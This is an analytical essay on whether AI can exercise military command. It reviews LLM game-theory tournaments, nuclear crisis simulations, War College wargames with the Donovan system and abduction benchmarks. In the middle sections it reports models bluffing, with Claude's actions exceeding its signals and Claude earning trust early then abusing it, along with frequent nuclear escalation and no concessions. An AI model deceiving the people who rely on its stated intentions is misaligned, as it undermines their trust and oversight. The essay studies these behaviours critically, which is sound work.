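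Payne and Alloui-Cros set p, the chance that a match would end after each round, at 10, 25 or 75 per cent, so cooperation could benefit a player in the first two settings but hardly in the third. The models played against each other and against ten traditional programs, such as Tit for Tat, which copies its opponent's last move. Higher-scoring players multiplied from one phase to the next and weaker ones died out. Over seven tournaments the models made nearly 32,000 decisions, giving a written reason before each.

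Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash adapted to the odds. It cooperated in 85 per cent of its moves when p was 10 per cent, in 77 per cent when p was 25, and in only 2 per cent when p was 75. It ended that last tournament with sixteen of the twenty-four places, while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which cooperated in 96 per cent of its moves, died out. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku played in one tournament and was the most forgiving of the three, cooperating 63 per cent of the time straight after an opponent had exploited it. Payne's 2026 paper too generously describes it as a "flexible and sophisticated strategist".

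Some evidence suggests that the models' written reasons affected their moves. The most telling is a single case from the 75 per cent tournament, in which Gemini calculated that the match should last four rounds, when the right answer was one and a third, and then cooperated. That would have been sensible if the sum had been right. There is also a broader correlation. When GPT-4o mini discussed an opponent who had just defected, it retaliated 76 per cent of the time, and when it didn't discuss the opponent it never retaliated. However, a run of bad behaviour by the opponent might have prompted both the discussion and the retaliation.

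The models had to guess from the moves which program they were facing, and Gemini correctly identified one that alternated between cooperating and defecting. This is abduction on a small scale, but Hunter and Bowen have unfamiliar explanations in mind, whereas all ten programs were standard and the models had read about the game. One of the ten, a short piece of conventional code, only weighed four listed explanations of its opponent's behaviour. It finished first in the 10 per cent tournament with the better models and tied with Gemini in the final tournament, so picking from a short list was evidently enough to do well.

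### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne's 2026 simulations were far more detailed. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning.

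Every turn had three phases. In the first, the model assessed the situation, whether its opponent kept its word, and how well each side understood the other. In the second, it forecast the opponent's next move and rated its confidence in the forecast. In the third, it chose a public signal of what it meant to do and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Payne fed the text from each phase into the next, so the reasoning always came before the choice. Both sides moved at the same time, and each saw the other's signal and action only on the following turn. The actions came from a list of thirty, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

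Because signals were separate from actions, the models could bluff, and Claude did so most effectively. At low levels of escalation, its actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time. At the middle levels, where the nuclear options begin, its actions went further than its signals in 70 per cent of cases. Its rivals could see this record but did not adjust. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time at any level, so its rivals stopped relying on its signals.

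Some scenarios had a deadline and others did not, and the models' win-loss records against each other nearly reversed between the two.

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

GPT-5.2 said it would hold back, and in games without a deadline it did so and lost ground until it was beaten, but it used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline. In a game about the survival of its regime, it seldom did as much as it threatened for eighteen turns. Gemini predicted an all-out conventional effort, but GPT-5.2 ordered several battlefield nuclear strikes. The simulation's accident rule, which occasionally escalates a nuclear action by a few steps, turned them into all-out nuclear war.

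The sample is small. If GPT-5.2's six wins had been spread at random across its twelve games, the chance of all six falling in the eight games with a deadline would have been about 3 per cent. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios. In one of the four deadline scenarios, leaders were told that the side which hesitated faced total annihilation, which might make a player act hastily even without a deadline. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

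At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through accidents. No model picked any of the eight options for conceding, withdrawing or surrendering, even when it was losing badly. The mildest option any model chose was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices.

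Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, an idea that goes back to *I, Warbot*. The rules of the game offer a more ordinary explanation. Whichever side escalated further on a turn gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Threats of strategic attack counted for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so the scoring rewarded first use. The models didn't see the scores assigned to the options, but they saw who had gained ground. Several of the prompts also warned that backing down would look weak and invite further challenges. The lack of concessions is poor evidence of how these models would behave elsewhere until somebody runs the same crises with a reward for compromise.

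The models behaved very differently under the same rules, so the rules can't explain everything. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario about holding an alliance together, the game ran for forty turns and neither side went beyond talking about nuclear weapons.

### Could such a model command?

The transcripts are awkward for Hunter and Bowen. In one deadline game, GPT-5.2 kept making threats it didn't carry out, and Gemini's output raised the possibility that this "crying wolf" was hiding preparations for a real strike. That looks like abduction from evidence that an enemy may have planted. Hunter and Bowen could answer that the model was repeating patterns from its training text, but they would need a test that distinguishes this from the reasoning of officers, who also learn from books at staff colleges.

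Payne goes too far when he calls the deception spontaneous. He instructed the models to assess the enemy's honesty and their own, and gave them separate boxes for what they would say and what they would do. Some of the most striking lines also drew on the prompts. Gemini wrote of projecting "unpredictable bravado" while calculating coldly underneath, but it was playing a leader described in its brief as unpredictable, cunning and full of bravado. Claude's habit of earning trust early and abusing it later is better evidence of spontaneous deception, since nothing in the instructions called for that plan.

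Hunter and Bowen's argument gets more support from what Gemini did with its suspicion. Gemini had produced the right explanation but still forecast another threat, and GPT-5.2 went well beyond that. In the regime game, too, Gemini relied on GPT-5.2's long record of restraint, and it lost for the reason Hume would have given, that past behaviour does not guarantee future behaviour. Hunter and Bowen say that command requires the judgement to know which kind of reasoning to trust, and here that judgement failed. People fail in the same way. In October 1973 Israeli intelligence discounted an Egyptian build-up partly because earlier ones had come to nothing.

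A model could reason well about strategy and still be unfit to command. An army that had tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without deadlines would have thought it too cautious. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) warns that testing a model in a single scenario may not be enough. However well a commander reasons, his superiors need to know roughly what he will do when time runs short. They must also set his aims, the part of the decision that Goldfarb and Lindsay reserve for people.

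The game also did much of a commander's work for the models. It gave them the stakes, a list of everything they could do, and a truthful report of what the enemy had done on the previous turn. The models didn't have to think of options beyond the thirty listed, or decide whether a patrol's odd report about straw on a lane meant anything.

Payne doesn't propose that language models should make nuclear decisions. In *Shall we play a game?*, his account of the simulations for general readers, Payne (2026) expects, much as he did in 2015, that armed forces will soon use AI in lower-level combat decisions. His experiments have not tested AI in such decisions, because the models played heads of state and none commanded troops in a battle.

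## How the paper was used and how its claims fared, 2023 to 2026

*We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* attracted readers well before scholars began citing it. At one point after the journal had placed the paper in its first issue of 2024, the publisher's page showed 9,232 views and no citations in Crossref, a database of references between scholarly works. Both numbers are weak evidence of how much the paper was read or used, because a view may come from someone who read only the abstract, and journals are slow, so early replies might still have been under review.

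Hunter and Bowen also presented their argument on Angry Planet, a podcast about war. The episode's list of topics includes "Targeting things is a command decision". Armies already use AI to find targets, so if choosing a target counts as command, the argument covers software now in service as well as an imagined AI general.

### The US Army War College

The paper's clearest influence is at the US Army War College, which educates senior officers. In the Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur*, Barry and Wilcox quote Hunter and Bowen on judgement with approval and adopt their definitions of inductive and abductive logic. They apply these to generative AI, which produces text and images, and conclude that it cannot perform abduction. They also cite Barry's "bounded novelty theorem", which they say demonstrates that generative AI is unreliable and inconsistent. Sceptical readers cannot check the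 theorem from the article, which gives neither its assumptions nor its proof.

Barry and Wilcox's recommendation fits the argument badly. They want the Army to invest in hybrid systems that join generative AI to symbolic AI, which works through rules written by people. Such rules let a machine deduce, but on Larson's view, which Hunter and Bowen follow, adding deduction to induction does not produce abduction, so a hybrid would still lack it. Barry and Wilcox also value "deterministic" systems, which always give the same answer to the same question. That is an advantage in working out a brigade's fuel but no help with straw on a lane, because a deterministic program that doesn't account for straw will miss it every time.

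Barry and Wilcox could reply that the person does the abductive reasoning and the machine does the calculations, and they cite Johnson for the view that people handle the unforeseen. That division of work suits questions about fuel, but they call teams of people and hybrid AI "essential" at the strategic level, where most of the hard questions are about what an enemy or an ally intends and there is little to calculate.

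By winter 2026 the claim had moved further from its source. Wilcox and Metcalf repeat both of Hunter and Bowen's definitions without quotation marks and cite *Neocentaur* for them. They don't cite Hunter and Bowen in the notes, so a reader would not learn that the claim began as a disputed philosophical argument. They support it with Lawrence Freedman's history of command since the Korean War, in which they say he found no meaningful pattern, but the lack of a pattern would leave officers with as little to learn from as machines.

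### Two exercises in July 2025

Wilcox and Metcalf add observations of officers using AI, which the 2023 paper lacked. The officers used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network.

On 18 July 2025, officers on a course for theatre army staffs played a wargame about US Army Pacific. The organisers had discouraged one team from using AI at the outset because of the results of earlier experiments. As soon as the rules allowed it, the team asked the AI tool Donovan for a plan. The plan looked sound but didn't account for resource limits, and the players took thirty minutes of play to realise this. Even then, one of them deferred to Donovan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the team nearly lost the game because of the episode.

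This is a good example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. It has little to do with abduction, since checking a plan against the available resources is closer to bookkeeping. It is also unclear how much of the trouble came from the machine, because a colleague's first draft can narrow a team's thinking too, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A proper test would give some teams a flawed plan from Donovan and others the same plan from a fellow officer, then measure how long each team took to find the flaw.

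The danger of officers losing control of decisions to machines is still serious, because it doesn't depend on whether machines can reason. Barry and Wilcox contrast the centaur, whose human head directs an animal body, with the minotaur, whose animal head is in charge. They fear "minotaur drift", in which officers under pressure gradually hand over decisions they meant to keep. Their example is Lavender, an Israeli system that supplied a nearly endless list of targets in Gaza. Its designers intended people to oversee it, but in Barry and Wilcox's account those people offloaded their decisions to it. An operations officer in a US division gave them reason to expect the same elsewhere, telling them that a staff short of people or experience in a crisis often finds it easier "to edit than create".

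Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners think about a problem before they put it to a machine, and that they stop using the machine when they no longer understand their own plan. This is sensible, but it gives up much of the time the software was meant to save.

The other exercise, on 1 July, was on a basic course for Army strategists. The students had to propose a US policy in response to a Chinese cyber-attack, and their final proposal was much less aggressive than Donovan's first one. The lead facilitator then remarked that students had been leaving Taiwan out of their proposals ever since it stopped being a popular topic in the news. The scenario, the students' papers and Donovan's output hadn't mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf treat Donovan's omission as a failure of abduction, because nothing in the material pointed to Taiwan.

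That is a strange use of the term. They define abduction as making inferences about problems with no precedent, but analysts have written about China and Taiwan for decades, and GPT-4o was almost certainly trained on much of their work. Overlooking a familiar connection is a failure to recognize what is relevant, rather than a failure of abduction. Wilcox and Metcalf add that no amount of prompting will produce unforeseen insights from a limited model. Asking Donovan which regional disputes the attack might be connected with would have tested this, but they don't report that anyone did.

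The case also does not show a difference between people and machines, since the students missed Taiwan too. The facilitator noticed the omission by comparing this class with earlier ones, which is induction from past cases. Finding a real difference would require giving the same scenario to many officers and many models separately and counting how often each group brought up Taiwan.

Wilcox and Metcalf call the evidence from both exercises "anecdotal and experiential", and the War College is extending its use of AI in wargames to investigate further. The evidence is also dated, since GPT-4o was already more than a year old in July 2025. In earlier trials with US Army North, language models had been unreliable at calculation, at reasoning about geography and at remembering long exchanges, but Wilcox and Metcalf concede that the technology has advanced since then.

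### A citation in an endnote

Outside the War College, *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* (2025), by the Italian Army major Vincenzo Gallitelli, cites Hunter and Bowen once, in a note that lists several works. Gallitelli shares their premise that AI reasons inductively, and one of his headings calls it "The Final Frontier of Inductive Reasoning". But he concludes that armies should improve AI planning tools and use them under supervision.

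His main example is COA-GPT, an experimental system from the US Army's research laboratory. It uses a language model to draft courses of action, the alternative plans that a staff puts to its commander. A staff may need hours or days to draft these plans and usually has time to compare only two or three, while COA-GPT can produce dozens, each in seconds.

The trouble is that COA-GPT's scoring can favor a bloodier plan over one that mostly avoids fighting. A plan earns 10 points for destroying an enemy force or taking key ground, and loses 10 when a friendly unit is lost or retreats. A plan that destroys five enemy units and loses three friendly ones would score 20, while one that takes a bridge and gets the remaining enemy units to leave without a fight by threatening their supply road would score 10. Gallitelli compares this with the body counts the Pentagon used to measure progress in Vietnam.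 COA-GPT also gives each unit a single order at the start. When tested in the video game StarCraft II, it lost more of its own units than methods that revise their orders during the fight.

Gallitelli's proposed "COA-GPT 2.0" would attach probabilities and ranges of risk to each plan. Hunter and Bowen would object that assigning probabilities still assumes a list of possible situations. Gallitelli also wants live exercises in which both sides use AI, partly so that the system can learn from real events instead of invented ones, and he cites Hunter and Bowen's paper when he proposes them. The citation makes sense as support for testing commanders under uncertainty, but not for giving the machine better data, because the paper's abstract says that more data will not solve the problem.

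Other work on AI and command mostly does not discuss forms of inference. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025) draws on interviews with British defence practitioners, lawyers and people responsible for adopting AI. It predicts that AI will change command posts and soldiers' sense of their profession, and it lists legal accountability and the role of private companies among the difficulties. Freedman's (2026) review of Anthony King's book *AI, Automation, and War*, published under the same title, describes the case that King, a sociologist, makes against speculation about future war. King emphasises social and political forces, including the armed forces' reliance on companies such as Microsoft and Palantir. If he is right, headquarters could adopt AI because of contracts and habit, whether or not AI can reason like a general.

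Armed forces are adopting AI without waiting for the philosophical debate to be settled. City AM's *UK defence chief* describes a new British task force with powers to bypass normal procurement and bring AI into battlefield planning and other work faster. Sir Richard Knighton, the defence chief who founded the task force, thinks a force that cannot keep pace with new AI models will lose.

### The case for a smaller headquarters

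Some advocates of automation base their case on the size of military staffs, which is a better argument than speed. Benjamin Jensen and Matthew Strohmeyer made this case in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a July 2025 report for CSIS, a Washington think tank. In Gallitelli's summary, Jensen argues that modern staffs still resemble Napoleon's and have grown too large to coordinate well. Large headquarters are also easy to find and hit. Ukraine struck Russian command posts at Chornobaivka, near Kherson, so often that three US Army officers called the place a "graveyard of command posts".

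Jensen proposes giving routine staff work to AI agents, programs that take a series of steps towards a goal without asking a person at each one. The agents would combine intelligence reports, model threats and make some limited decisions, while a few officers made the important ones. Plans would change continually as reports came in, instead of through the usual sequence of staff meetings and orders. Jensen also warns that general-purpose models may lack military knowledge and that officers may stop thinking for themselves.

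Hunter and Bowen don't address this trade-off. They compare the machine with what command requires, but an army has to compare it with the headquarters it would otherwise have. A command post of twelve people with fallible software may be a better choice than one of two hundred that a missile destroys on the second day. Wilcox and Metcalf make the more practical reply that if a model cannot calculate or remember reliably, agents built on it will make the same mistakes through a whole chain of tasks, with nobody checking the steps.

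The evidence for the staff savings varies in quality. Gallitelli reports that units with the AI system Maven matched the targeting performance of the 2003 Iraq War with 20 soldiers instead of 2,000. His source is a news article reporting statements by Palantir, which supplies the software. In *Fighting with Data* (US Army War College Press, August 2026), Anthony Pfaff cites a Georgetown University report for a similar result in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, but says only that the work had once taken "significantly more people". Even Gallitelli's comparison is about finding and processing targets, a task that rules and routine had already made regular.

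*Trust in AI*, from the London defence institute RUSI, agrees that armies still give people work that technology does better and faster, and expects AI to have an essential role across command and control. Andrew Hill and Dustin Blair went further in *Alien Oracles*, a September 2025 article for War on the Rocks. According to Wilcox and Metcalf, they expect that commanders will carry out strategies from advanced AI that are valid but that no human can understand.

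Pfaff points out that a good plan may fail through bad luck and a poor one may succeed by accident, so even the result of such a strategy may not show whether it was valid or whether the machine deserved trust.

Pfaff nevertheless thinks that AI is "particularly valuable in supporting abductive reasoning", so two opposite views of abduction are in print at the same college. He imagines armoured vehicles in a valley, too spread out for a defence and too irregular for an attack. A model flags the pattern as odd. Soldiers guess that it may be a feint, or that the vehicles are protecting something valuable such as air defences, and they have the model look for radio signals and supply traffic that would fit either explanation. The model revises its assessment as reports arrive.

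In this story the soldiers think of the explanations. The model detects the surprise and gathers the evidence, which is most of the labour, but the scene is still consistent with Hunter and Bowen's view of what machines lack. Elsewhere, Pfaff lists "generating candidate explanations" among the machine's own tasks, and Hunter and Bowen deny that claim.

### Unfamiliar problems

Experiments on that claim suggest that language models are capable of abduction, but weak at it. In *Language Models Do Not Follow Occam's Razor*, Yunxin Sun and Abulhair Saparov (2025) gave models an incomplete description of an invented world, along with some observations, and asked for hypotheses that would explain them. They marked the answers for simplicity as well as for fit. If three cats in such a world are all shy, "cats are shy" is a better explanation than a separate one for each cat. The models coped with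 simple worlds but often gave poor explanations in complicated ones. A machine that could only extend past patterns should have had trouble with the simple worlds as well.

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released *ARC-AGI-3*, a harder test for the models. It consists of interactive puzzles designed to be unfamiliar, whose rules and goals the player has to discover by trial and error. People could solve all of them, while the leading models scored under 1 per cent. At that point the results looked like strong evidence for Hunter and Bowen.

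By November the scores were very different. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

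A defender of Hunter and Bowen might suspect that developers trained the new models on similar puzzles after March, so that the test was no longer unfamiliar. That may be partly true, but it would mean that more data had fixed a weakness that more data was not supposed to fix. This defence would be stronger if scores fell back towards zero on the next unfamiliar kind of puzzle, and weaker each time they recovered within a few months. A defender could also argue that the improvement came from new training methods rather than from data or computing power. The abstract's claim would then stand as worded, but the "never" in the title would have little support.

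The puzzles still differ greatly from war. Their rules stay fixed while the player learns them, and the information on the screen is accurate. A wrong guess wastes a few moves, and its result appears at once. No opponent studies the player's habits to exploit them, a possibility that the models in Payne's nuclear simulations at least had to allow for. The scores are therefore strong evidence against Wilcox and Metcalf's claim that machines fail at new problems "by the nature of their very design", but much weaker evidence against the view that machines can't be trusted with war because feedback comes too slowly and information is too often deceptive. Gallitelli's live exercises would be a closer test, because both sides would have strong reasons to feed the other's machine false information.
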